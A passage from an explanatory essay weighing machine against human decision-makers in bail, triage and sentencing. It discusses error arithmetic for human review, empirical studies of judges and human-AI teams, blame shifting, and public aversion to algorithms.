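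The better program's advantage comes from a simulation. Actual enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended, and none of the three columns measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Still, a defender who rejects the better program should be able to name something important that it makes worse. Reducing road injuries passes a similar test fairly easily. The reply usually fails in sentencing, because the people most likely to reoffend may be less to blame, as many young offenders are.

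Critics also argue that people can contest a stated measure, as patient groups did with the liver score, and the health study helps them again. The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they tried a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure. (The trade publication HealthExec gives the figure as 84 percent.)

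But the researchers succeeded because they had unusual access to the software's inputs, outputs and purpose. Most companies keep such products private, and the maker of COMPAS refused to disclose how it calculated its scores, calling the method a trade secret. Cox describes another case, in which an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, who was then denied federal housing assistance until a conscientious official looked into it. People harmed by a measure can contest it only if it is public and someone has the power to change it. A language model that decides cases from a general instruction to be fair may not have a stated measure. Its critics would have to infer one from its decisions, as critics of judges already do.

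## Can a human check keep the machine's accuracy?

Many defenders of human decisions would accept a compromise in which the machine recommends and a person decides. This is meant to keep the machine's accuracy while having a human who can answer for the result. Critics reply that the person's changes often make the decisions worse, so the compromise loses some of that accuracy.

Suppose a machine errs in 10 of 100 cases. A reviewer checks all 100, corrects 4 of the errors and makes 9 of the 90 right answers wrong, which leaves 10 − 4 + 9 = 15 errors. She increases the number of errors by half, even though she catches 40 percent of the machine's mistakes and leaves 90 percent of its right answers alone.

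A check reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more answers than she spoils:

m × c > (1 − m) × s

A human reviewer raises the machine's accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. If the machine errs in 10 percent of cases, the share of its errors that she corrects must be more than nine times the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones. If the machine errs in only 1 percent of cases, the first share must be more than 99 times the second, so a reviewer who improves a mediocre machine's accuracy may reduce a better machine's accuracy.

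If the reviewer always agrees with the machine, c and s are both zero and the check changes nothing. If she overrules it at random in a yes-or-no decision, c equals s, and accuracy falls whenever the machine is right more than half the time. But even a check that lowers the machine's accuracy can be better than leaving the machine out. If people working alone would make 20 errors in 100 cases, the reviewer's 15 are halfway between their 20 and the machine's 10.

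### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A program scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 18 percent of cases. They released 54 percent of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12 percent of those it recommended releasing.

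A judge might overrule the program only because she wants to release more people, which isn't a mistake in prediction. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the program at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85 percent of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the program had released the 85 percent with the lowest scores. They couldn't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they looked at how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges and extended that trend to estimate the result of releasing everyone below a given score.

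At the same release rates, the judges' overrides raised misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the program, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

The other 10 percent of judges did better than the program. They had similar experience and politics to their colleagues and overruled the program about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, none of which the program considered. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

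Letting only the better judges overrule the program would help only if a court could identify them, which would be difficult. The researchers could estimate how many such judges there were but could not reliably tell which ones they were, even though the judges had heard about 600 cases each on average.

The setting also limits what the results show about human judgment. Judges generally decided before the hearing, using a written report. The hearing took place by video, usually lasted less than five minutes and typically included no questions from the judge. A judge who listened to the defendant might do better, but defending human judgment on that ground means asking for a different kind of hearing from the one this city held.

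In the randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, however, the judge did better than the tool would have done alone. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge disagreed with the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. Seeing the recommendation made the judge about 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it but did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following the tool automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, and Llama 3, an open-source language model, also did worse than the judge.

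The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues set the program to release as many people as each judge did, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County recommendations as issued, which tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions. A program can rank defendants well and still recommend too much bail because someone set its threshold too low. The problem with the Dane County tool may have been its threshold rather than its forecasts, but a judge who overruled it was still often right, so the cost objection's first premise is false for that tool.

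### Experiments outside the courts

The largest survey of such experiments, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

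When people performed better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. One research team ran the same experiment with different tasks, and two of those tasks together show both patterns.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
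| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. This counts against the compromise, because the cost objection applies only where the machine is better than people, and in those cases human review usually lowers accuracy. The loss may be modest, though. In the hotel task, the AI alone was 18 points more accurate than people alone, and people with AI were 14 points more accurate. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

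A newer analysis shows that human review can lose accuracy because people often reject the AI's correct answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to predicting rearrest. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, but people accepted the correction only 34 percent of the time. In another 13 cases, the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their own answer 80 percent of the time. Per 100 cases, then, people corrected about 10 of the AI's wrong answers and rejected about 14 of its right ones. The AI alone was wrong in 23 cases in 100, so by this rough arithmetic human review raised that to about 27.

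Berger and colleagues also tested an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The second person agreed with the AI in 71 percent of the disagreements where it was right and disagreed with it in 47 percent of those where it was wrong. The arrangement therefore corrected about 6 of the AI's answers and spoiled about 6, so people kept the final say with almost no loss of accuracy compared with the AI alone. But a court or hospital would have to pay a second reviewer in 22 to 49 percent of cases, and nobody would review a case again when the first person and the AI made the same mistake.

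People can also miss the largest errors. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict other people's scores in a maths test, helped by estimates from either a statistical model or other people. According to Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, 66 percent preferred the model when they had to accept its estimate unchanged, and letting them adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points. Their adjustments made the estimates less accurate, although the loss was not statistically significant for the model's estimates alone. The students were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones.

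A defender could use the same experiment to argue that a human check is worth losing some accuracy if people won't otherwise use the machine. That argument works only if the check persuades enough people to use it, and most of these students had already chosen the model when they couldn't adjust it.

Teams of people and AI systems can be more accurate than the AI systems alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), such teams answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly. The people alone got slightly more than a third right, and choosing the best AI on the team for each question would have got about three quarters right. Only 7.7 percent of final answers differed from both AI answers, so people seem to have helped mainly by choosing between the AIs' suggestions. This suggests that a reviewer can improve accuracy even when she knows much less than the machine, at least on questions with checkable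 answers. The finding may not apply to a judge who sees a single risk score, because she has no second suggestion to compare it with.

### Why the strengths don't add up

The compromise assumes that pairing a machine with a person preserves both the machine's consistency and the person's understanding of context. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call a version of this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for something a machine does badly.

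But relying on a machine can make a person worse at checking it. Like someone supervising a self-driving car, a doctor may look less closely at a scan once software has marked it as clear. After years of relying on the software, she may lose the skill to catch its mistakes. The combined system also no longer treats similar cases consistently when different reviewers overrule the machine for different reasons.

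Crootof and colleagues want regulators to treat the person and machine as one system, and they cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators have done this successfully. A rule for bail would then require the judge to approve the result, and would also cover how many cases she reviews in an hour and what she sees on the screen. Crootof and colleagues don't conclude that people should be removed from these decisions. They take no side on which decisions to delegate, partly because they disagree among themselves.

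### Who takes the blame

A weak check can also make a bad machine look acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world, 20 of which restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green argues that most research finds people cannot do the oversight these policies expect. The policies give officials a false sense of security, because an agency can adopt a faulty program and answer complaints by pointing to the employee who approves its decisions.

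That employee may end up in what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person in this position absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the company or agency behind the system. Recent work on oversight, such as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), still cites the idea.

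Suppose a hospital asks a nurse to approve 240 triage recommendations in an eight-hour shift. She has two minutes for each, can't see how the program reached them and gets a warning from her manager if she falls behind. The program is wrong about 1 patient in 100, so she would have to find two or three mistakes per shift. If she misses one and the patient dies, she is on record as having approved the recommendation. The hospital can discipline her, but that doesn't make the next mistake any easier to catch. It is also unfair to hold her answerable for something she couldn't control, which is a problem for anyone who defends human review on the grounds that it keeps someone answerable.

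Judges can also shift blame to the program. Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can presumably say that she followed the program. Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so public pressure made the judges follow the program more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

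Green would require an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. Without that evidence, he says, the agency should not bring the algorithm into its staff's decisions. Someone making the cost objection could conclude from the same lack of evidence that the agency should remove the human instead. Which of them is right depends partly on how good the algorithm is by itself, which a failed human check doesn't establish. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people with AI did better on average than people alone, so an agency that waited for the evidence Green requires could miss that improvement.

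### Checks with another purpose

Defenders can reply that a human check need not improve average accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list nine kinds of role for a human in the loop, one of which is correcting errors. A person may also justify a decision, protect the dignity of whoever is subject to it, take responsibility, or slow the process down. If a defendant is entitled to hear why he is going to jail and to respond, comparing error rates doesn't show whether he was given the explanation and the chance to answer it.

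This is a good reply, but it works only if the check also lets people contest the decision. The bail hearings that Angelova and colleagues describe would do badly by this standard too. If the judge makes up her mind before a defendant appears by video, and then asks no questions, the defendant has little chance to contest the decision.

A court could also provide explanations and appeals without having a judge redo every case. The program could decide, and a judge could explain the result to any defendant who asked and reopen the case if the defendant pointed out a factual error. Because the judge would then have new information, her changes should be more accurate than overrides based on the same file the program used. If requiring her to approve every decision produces 15 errors instead of 10, defenders of that requirement have to say what it adds that is worth the 5 extra errors.

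Judges in the imaginary county could instead have only the power to stop detentions. They could release people whom the program would jail, but not jail people whom it would release. Wrongful detentions could then fall below the program's 500 a year but not rise above it. More people would miss court dates, and there would perhaps be more crime. These increases could be large if judges overruled detention as often as those in the mid-Atlantic city did. Someone who thinks it is much worse to jail a harmless person than to release a risky one might accept them.

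### What a worthwhile check would need

A reviewer does less damage if she sees only the cases where the machine is likely to be wrong. Suppose the machine decides 1,000 cases and makes 100 errors. It flags the 200 cases where its confidence is lowest, and these include 70 of the errors. The reviewer from the first example, who corrects 40 percent of errors and spoils 10 percent of right answers, would correct 28 of the flagged cases and spoil 13. That would leave 85 errors, compared with 150 if she reviewed all 1,000 cases.

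Sending a machine's low-confidence cases to a human reviewer works only if low confidence is a good sign of error and the reviewer can solve the hard cases. Two studies give reason for caution. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong on 76 of 122 low-confidence questions. People adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong, and those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9 percent of the time. In Dane County, the best rule Ben-Michael and colleagues found was to show the judge a recommendation only in extreme cases, and it reduced the error rate by just one percentage point.

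The stakes can also determine which cases a person sees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests people should approve a system's general settings, watch for exceptions while it runs, and personally approve decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. People who review only overall performance notice harm to an individual late, which is a reason to keep reviewing individual cases where a mistake would be hard to undo.

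Whichever cases she gets, the reviewer needs information the machine lacks, enough time to use it and the authority to change the result. She should record her own judgment before seeing the machine's, as in the arrangement Berger and colleagues tested. Her employer should record her overrides and their outcomes, and should share the blame when it gives her too little time.

The employer also has to find out whether the check helps. Ben-Michael and colleagues designed a method for testing this where the law requires a human to make every final decision. A court can run a trial like Dane County's, in which the judge decides every case but sees the machine's advice in only some of them. Comparing the outcomes with and without the advice shows whether it improves her decisions, and can sometimes show whether the machine would have done better alone.

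## Should public aversion to machine deciders count as a reason?

A human check that makes decisions less accurate might still be worth keeping if the public won't accept a machine without one. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the tendency to prefer a human decider to a machine that performs as well or better. If most people have this tendency, a legislature could cite it as a reason to reserve decisions for humans, whatever the error rates. Critics reply that disliking machines doesn't make human decisions any better, and that other people may lose their health or liberty because of that dislike.

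### Nine studies of aversion

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of people recruited online in the United States and Canada. In most of the studies, some participants read about a person making a decision and others read about a machine making it. They then rated from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for that person or machine to decide.

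| Decision | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery, child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery, child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike, kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Drone strike, successes and failures together | 3.53 | 1.90 |

The parole study compared a state committee with a supercomputer called CompNet. Participants read that the committee included legal and mental health experts, and that government agencies used CompNet for calculations, estimates and decisions. Some of the gap may reflect a preference for experts over a calculating machine. But the gap was almost as wide for driving, where the program was compared with an ordinary driver.

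In the surgery studies, a car has hit a child called Jason. He will probably be paralysed without an operation that has a 5 percent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. A doctor or a computer system decides to operate. People might object to the computer because they expect it to choose badly, so Bigman and Gray told participants how the operation turned out. Even when Jason recovered completely, participants thought it less permissible for the computer to have decided than for the doctor. In the drone studies, similarly, the gap in permissibility between a colonel and a computer system called CompNet was not significantly different when the missile killed a terrorist and caused only minor injuries to civilians than when it missed him and killed four children.

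One good outcome doesn't show that a decider is reliable, though. A participant could be glad that Jason recovered but doubt that the computer would do as well with the next child. These studies therefore show that people remain averse to machine deciders after one good outcome, but not that they would remain averse after a good record.

Participants also rated each decider's ability to think and feel. They gave the parole committee 3.70 out of 5 for feeling and CompNet only 1.20, with a smaller gap for thinking (3.88 against 2.73). These ratings statistically accounted for part of the aversion in the parole study and all of it in the surgery studies. But people may rate a machine's mind low because they already object to the machine deciding. When Bigman and Gray gave the surgery computer an expressive voice and had it claim to have emotions, participants thought it somewhat more capable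 of feeling, but did not find letting it decide significantly more permissible. The researchers suggest that an emotional computer may have seemed eerie, which would have cancelled any benefit.

### When the machine advises or has a better record

Many participants accepted a machine that only gave advice. When 100 people chose who should decide about Jason's surgery, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 wanted the computer.

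In another study, participants saw success rates for the doctor and the computer and chose between them. When both succeeded 75 percent of the time, only 7 percent of participants chose the computer. When the computer succeeded 95 percent of the time and the doctor 75 percent, 72 percent chose the computer. If these participants believed the figures, the 28 percent who stayed with the doctor thought a human decision was worth giving up at least 20 percentage points in the chance of success, while the majority thought it was worth less than that.

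This is probably the most useful result for the cost objection, because only this study of the nine made participants choose between a human decider and a clearly better machine. Most chose the machine. The choice was hypothetical, and a parent might choose differently, but the result suggests that people who dislike machines deciding don't necessarily want to reserve the decision for humans when a machine would be clearly better.

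The result changed when participants saw only one decider. Bigman and Gray told a new group that doctors succeed 75 percent of the time on average, then asked each person to rate either a doctor or a computer with a success rate of 75 or 95 percent. The computer with a 95 percent success rate scored 2.63 for permissibility and the doctor with a 75 percent rate scored 2.94, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A higher success rate did not significantly change the ratings of either the computer or the doctor. People usually hear about machines in a similar way, through single stories that don't include the human record for comparison.

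### Which decisions people mind most

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 American adults about 100 uses and treatments of AI. Each person rated twelve of them from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), and ticked any of five qualities that applied, such as being risky or unnatural.

| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
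|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentencing without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 50% | 62% |
| Robot surgery with no doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 63% | 49% |
| Asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 46% | 72% |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 50% | 67% |
| Driving a car with no human aboard | 3.43 | 94% | 28% | 38% |
| Eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 20% | 60% |
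| Emergency triage | 3.75 | 68% | 38% | 46% |
| Drug discovery | 4.89 | 42% | 14% | 29% |

Participants considered a driverless car about as risky as machine sentencing but far more acceptable. They were more likely to call machine sentencing unnatural and to say it reduced accountability. Across all 100 items, perceived risk and benefit explained 69.6 percent of the variation in average acceptability. Adding dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability raised this to 91.4 percent. Aversion therefore seems to involve more than a fear of mistakes, although people may also attribute bad qualities to any use they already dislike. When Eriksson and colleagues made a deliberately strict adjustment for this, the five qualities explained 46.6 percent of the variation.

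Some of the gap between courts and hospitals may also come from the wording of the questions. The sentencing question ruled out human review, while the triage question referred only to "using AI", which could include a nurse checking the result.

People who use AI still want to keep it out of parts of their lives. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, 62 percent of whom viewed it positively. The researchers asked how much of various everyday tasks respondents would want an AI to do if it could do them completely. Only 15 percent of answers were "the entire amount", and 16 percent were "none". On a scale from 0 to 4, travel scored highest, at 2.40, and mental health and emotional support scored lowest, at 1.51. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it. That worry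 is a reason to keep doing personal tasks such as writing letters, but it has little to do with who should decide bail.

Survey participants also described how the AI should do each task. Many wanted it to do much of the work alongside them, and some wanted to approve the result. But participants explicitly asked for human oversight or the final say in only 8.8 percent of usable answers, so the wish for a human veto may be weaker than the low figure for full automation suggests.

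### Where people prefer the machine

Algorithm aversion has exceptions. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which people stopped relying on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still outperformed humans. They also cite studies in which people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a human's. They think the type of task explains much of the conflict between these findings, because people rely on algorithms less when a task seems subjective.

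People may object less to a machine that enforces moral rules than to one that decides what those rules should be. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) had participants read about a company that put either an AI or an executive in charge of checking that its suppliers treated workers ethically. Those who read about the AI were slightly more willing to buy the company's shoes (4.88 against 4.53 out of 7). In a study about a bank, participants also thought the AI less likely than the human to have ulterior motives (3.02 against 4.36).

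The most direct test did not support this explanation, although it makes sense, since participants read that the executives' pay depended on profits, and a computer has no bonus to protect. The researchers told some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical rules. If the AI's advantage came from its apparent lack of such motives, the warning should have reduced that advantage. Instead, the warning made people less willing to buy from either company, and the gap between the two stayed about the same.

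The last study asked people whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (human) to 100 (AI). The average was 46.9 when the job was to apply existing standards and 34.5 when it was to set them. Both averages favour the human, so once people had to compare the two, they didn't prefer the AI even for applying standards. Still, the difference suggests that the public would more readily accept a program that applies a legislature's bail threshold than one that chooses the threshold.

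Liking a machine's moral advice is different from wanting the machine to decide. Readers who rated GPT-4o's advice slightly above a newspaper ethicist's weren't asked to give it power over anyone.

### Blame for the same act

Once something has gone wrong, the question shifts from who may decide to whom to blame. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 5,904 Americans to read dozens of scenarios in which either a person or a machine did the same thing. Participants judged machines mainly by how much harm they caused, and people by both harm and intention.

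People don't judge machines by their intentions, which helps explain why participants treated accidents so differently. If a driver hits someone by accident, people may excuse him because he didn't mean to, but they don't excuse a machine for that reason. In the scenarios about self-driving cars, participants were more forgiving of human drivers. They also tended to judge machines more harshly when the harm was physical.

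The pattern reversed for unfairness. Participants judged a person more harshly than a machine for making a biased decision about hiring, promotion or university admission. They also gave a person more credit for correcting a bias. Hidalgo and colleagues attribute this difference mostly to intention. Although the women are rejected either way, a manager who rejects them may seem to despise them, whereas a program that does so may seem to have made a technical error.

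An experiment by Malle and colleagues, described by Hidalgo and colleagues, found a similar difference in a moral dilemma. A repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine can switch a runaway train to a side track, where it will kill one miner, or let it crash and kill the four miners aboard. People blamed the man for switching the train and the robot for failing to switch it. They seemed to expect the robot to minimise deaths, while holding the man responsible for the death he chose to cause. The result is fragile, because a repetition with 200 people found only a slight, statistically insignificant difference in the same direction.

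People don't always blame the machine more for physical harm. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, found that when a human driver and an automated car shared control and both erred, people blamed the driver more. People therefore seem to judge a machine most harshly when it causes physical harm by accident and no human also erred, and less harshly when the wrong looks like prejudice or a human shares the fault.

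### What blame does to the people in charge

When people blame machines more harshly than humans, a safer machine can look like a worse choice to anyone who has to answer for it. Suppose human drivers cause 100 crashes in a city and the public assigns one unit of blame for each. A driverless fleet would cause only 40, but the public would assign three units for each. Switching to the fleet would prevent 60 crashes but raise the total blame from 100 units to 120, so a mayor who wanted to avoid blame would keep the human drivers.

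Milder blame of machines for unfairness creates the opposite danger, because a company that faces less anger when its software rejects women than when its managers do has less reason to check the software. The programme that gave sicker Black patients fewer places than white patients could have run for years without anyone seeing a prejudiced person to blame. A defender of human decisions could fairly argue that public anger helps keep officials honest, and that handing decisions to machines would weaken that anger.

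Hidalgo and colleagues found one effect that works against this. In scenarios about creative work, participants tended to move responsibility for an AI's failure up the chain of command. If people did the same when a hospital's triage program failed, they would blame the managers who bought it, unless a nurse who had to approve its recommendations became the "moral crumple zone" and took the blame instead.

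People are also not obviously wrong to judge machines by results, and the cost objection depends on their doing so. The mistake is to judge a machine by one bad result when its whole record is available, and to compare that result with perfection instead of with how human drivers perform on the same roads.

### Is aversion evidence that something is wrong?

A defender might say that machine judges must lack something important, since so many people object to them. People often notice a problem before they can explain it, so an official who ignored every unexplained worry would miss some real problems.

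Critics answer with a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by showing that its cause is unrelated to whether the belief is true.

1. People would feel the same aversion whether the machine decided well or badly.
2. A feeling that would be the same either way is no evidence that the machine decides badly.
3. So aversion is no evidence that the machine decides badly.

The first premise is too strong, because most participants changed their choice when they could compare the two deciders' records. Their ratings of a single decider seem to support the premise, since a computer with a 95 percent success rate did not score significantly better than one with 75 percent. But the doctor's rating didn't vary with the success rate either, and it's implausible that people don't care how skilled their doctor is. Participants may have been rating who has the right to decide, which needn't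 depend on skill.

A more modest version of the argument works better. People who know nothing about a new machine have some reason to expect it to be worse than an experienced doctor, and their aversion may express that expectation. Once researchers have measured how often the machine and the doctor err, the expectation adds very little to what is known. A regulator who has the crash records of a driverless fleet learns almost nothing more about its safety from a survey in which 94 percent of people call driverless cars risky.

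The debunking argument doesn't apply to objections unrelated to error rates. Many of those who rejected machine sentencing said it reduces accountability, and the secrecy around COMPAS suggests they may be right. But if accountability is the problem, a legislature can examine it directly and ask whether disclosure and appeals would solve it. The survey shows that people care about accountability, but it doesn't show whether a particular court has it.

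Unnaturalness is a poorer guide. Hidalgo and colleagues mention that religious scribes in Paris once declared printing demonic, and few people would now treat that reaction as evidence against books. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of it (a correlation of 0.22), and that the most familiar uses tended to be the most acceptable. The aversion may fade with familiarity. But people who already accept AI may also use it more, or users may stop noticing dangers they were right to worry about.

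The objection that machines lack feeling is harder to dismiss, because people may be correct about that. If CompNet can't feel anything, it can't pity a prisoner, and some people think that only someone capable of pity should have power over one. This is an argument about the value of a human decision, and it would have to succeed even if nobody agreed with it. Other critics call the preference for human deciders human chauvinism, but that charge also needs its own argument.

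The same caution applies when people favour a machine. Participants remained more willing to buy from the company with the AI monitor even after learning that the AI had put money ahead of ethics. Anyone who discounts aversion because people hold it regardless of the evidence should discount this trust too.

### The cost of lost trust

A feeling can matter even if it is mistaken, because people act on it. Patients who distrust machine triage might stay away from the emergency department, and defendants who don't recognise a program's authority might ignore its orders. The cost objection should therefore subtract this harm from the machine's advantage:

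net gain = errors avoided × harm per error − harm caused by distrust

In the imaginary county, the bail program would prevent 300 wrongful detentions a year, or 9,000 days in jail. Suppose some defendants miss court because they refuse to take a program seriously, and each spends 30 days in jail as a result. If 3 percent of the 10,000 defendants did this, they would spend 9,000 days in jail, so a fairly small loss of cooperation could cancel the gain from greater accuracy.

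The studies described here don't show whether distrust has such effects, because they measured ratings, hypothetical choices and intentions, not whether people obeyed a machine's decision. People may use something that the public rates as unacceptable. Driverless cars scored 3.43 out of 7, below the neutral point of 4, yet Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers in several cities. But those passengers chose to ride, and a defendant at a bail hearing has no similar choice.

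Trust could also rise if people see a machine as free of ulterior motives. A defendant who expects prejudice from the local judge might find a program's decision easier to accept. A county could test this by introducing the program in some courtrooms and comparing how many defendants return to court with those in the other courtrooms.

Even where public distrust is harmful, it justifies reserving decisions for humans only temporarily. A hospital might keep nurses in charge of triage while patients get used to a new system, publish the results and reconsider after two years. Someone whose only argument was distrust would have to let the system take over once patients were comfortable with it.

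Letting distrust settle the matter is also uncomfortable. If patients distrusted female surgeons, a hospital that employed them might lose some patients, but most people would want it to confront the prejudice rather than give in. The comparison is imperfect, because excluding a qualified woman wrongs her and excluding a program probably wrongs nobody. But in both cases, patients get worse surgery because other patients distrust the better surgeon.

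### May voters simply prefer a human?

The remaining defence is that citizens are entitled to make some choices just because they want to, whether or not their aversion to machine deciders is accurate or has bad effects. A city may keep an inefficient old market or refuse to build a motorway through a park without proving that the alternative would have been worse. On this view, voters who want human judges may have them and accept the disadvantages.

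Woods has the best reply. He distinguishes preferences that burden the person who holds them from preferences that burden the public, and this distinction applies to courts as well as to driving. A voter who insists on human bail judges risks almost nothing, because that voter is unlikely to be among the 300 people wrongly jailed each year. Those people may also be too few, or too unpopular, to change an election result.

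This objection is serious, but it proves less than Woods may want. Nearly every law, including a speed limit, burdens some people to satisfy the preferences of others. Woods's argument shows that voters owe a justification to the people they burden, but not that the voters' preference counts for nothing. Voters who believe that every defendant deserves a human judge are offering a justification, even if a defendant in jail finds it unconvincing.

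The public's preference for human deciders should get less weight when following it would lead to more bad outcomes. When the doctor and the computer had equal success rates, 93 percent of participants chose the doctor, and a hospital that followed their preference would have no more bad outcomes than if it used the computer. When the computer's success rate was 20 points higher, following the minority who still wanted the doctor would mean 20 more bad outcomes in every 100 cases. A legislature could reasonably let public preference decide when success rates are close, and require a much stronger reason for choosing a human when the machine is far better.

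A legislature that claims to respect the public's preference would also need to know what that preference is, and survey results differ. People who rate a machine on its own find it impermissible, but most people who see its better record next to a doctor's choose the machine. The legislature should probably rely on what people choose once they know the consequences. In the bail case, that means telling voters about the 300 detentions before asking them, and the people asked should include some who have been through the county's jail.

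A right to ask for a human avoids the conflict when a patient is choosing a surgeon, because those who want a human can have one without imposing that choice on anyone else. It works less well in an emergency department, where patients compete for the same doctors. If a patient with a sprained ankle asks for a nurse to assess him, and the nurse rates his case as more urgent than it is, he moves ahead of someone with a stroke who was content to be assessed by the machine.

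## Is the value of a human decision only symbolic?

A right to ask for a human makes sense only if having a human decide does something for the person who asks. Critics suspect that it often doesn't. They argue that a human decision that leaves everyone it affects worse off than a machine's would have expresses respect for those people without treating them with respect, like a hospital that sends a patient flowers instead of the drug he needs.

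In real cases, reserving a decision for humans rarely leaves everyone worse off in hindsight. In the imaginary county, judges wrongly jail 800 defendants a year and the program would wrongly jail 500. If 200 people are in both groups, switching to the program spares 600 people but wrongly jails 300 others, who would have been better off with a judge. Critics therefore have to base their charge on risk. Before the hearings, nobody knows who will be in which group, and the average defendant is less likely to be wrongly jailed with the program.

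### An argument borrowed from markets

The critics' most developed argument comes from a similar dispute about what people should be allowed to sell. Many people object to markets in kidneys, blood or surrogacy because they think putting a price on these things is disrespectful. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) gives the example of someone who starts offering a spouse money, and so seems to be saying that their own time is worth more. The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski call such objections semiotic. Brennan compares markets to a language in *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015), a Bleeding Heart Libertarians post about his and Jaworski's article of the same name.

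What a payment means, like what a word means, depends on convention, and conventions can change. Sparks (2017), in *Can't Buy Me Love*, a reply to Brennan and Jaworski's article, summarises their argument that if a market would improve the supply, quality or availability of some good, a society shouldn't ban it because of what it seems to express. They think the society should change the convention instead. According to a review of their book *Markets without Limits* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they want people to ask what a society gives up by keeping its conventions. If a ban on paying kidney donors led to 60 more deaths a year, the society would be giving up those 60 lives to keep its convention.

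The same reasoning applies to the bail program. Defendants may take its rulings to mean that they aren't worth a judge's time, but only because people in the county see machines that way. People elsewhere might feel insulted by the judge, who gives them a worse chance of release for the sake of ceremony. On this argument, the county should change its attitude and stop jailing 300 extra people a year. Robert Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons, even though he and Howard argued for banning human driving. But he supports the critics on one point in *Robots and respect* (2016), where he accepts that what counts as respect is partly a matter of convention.

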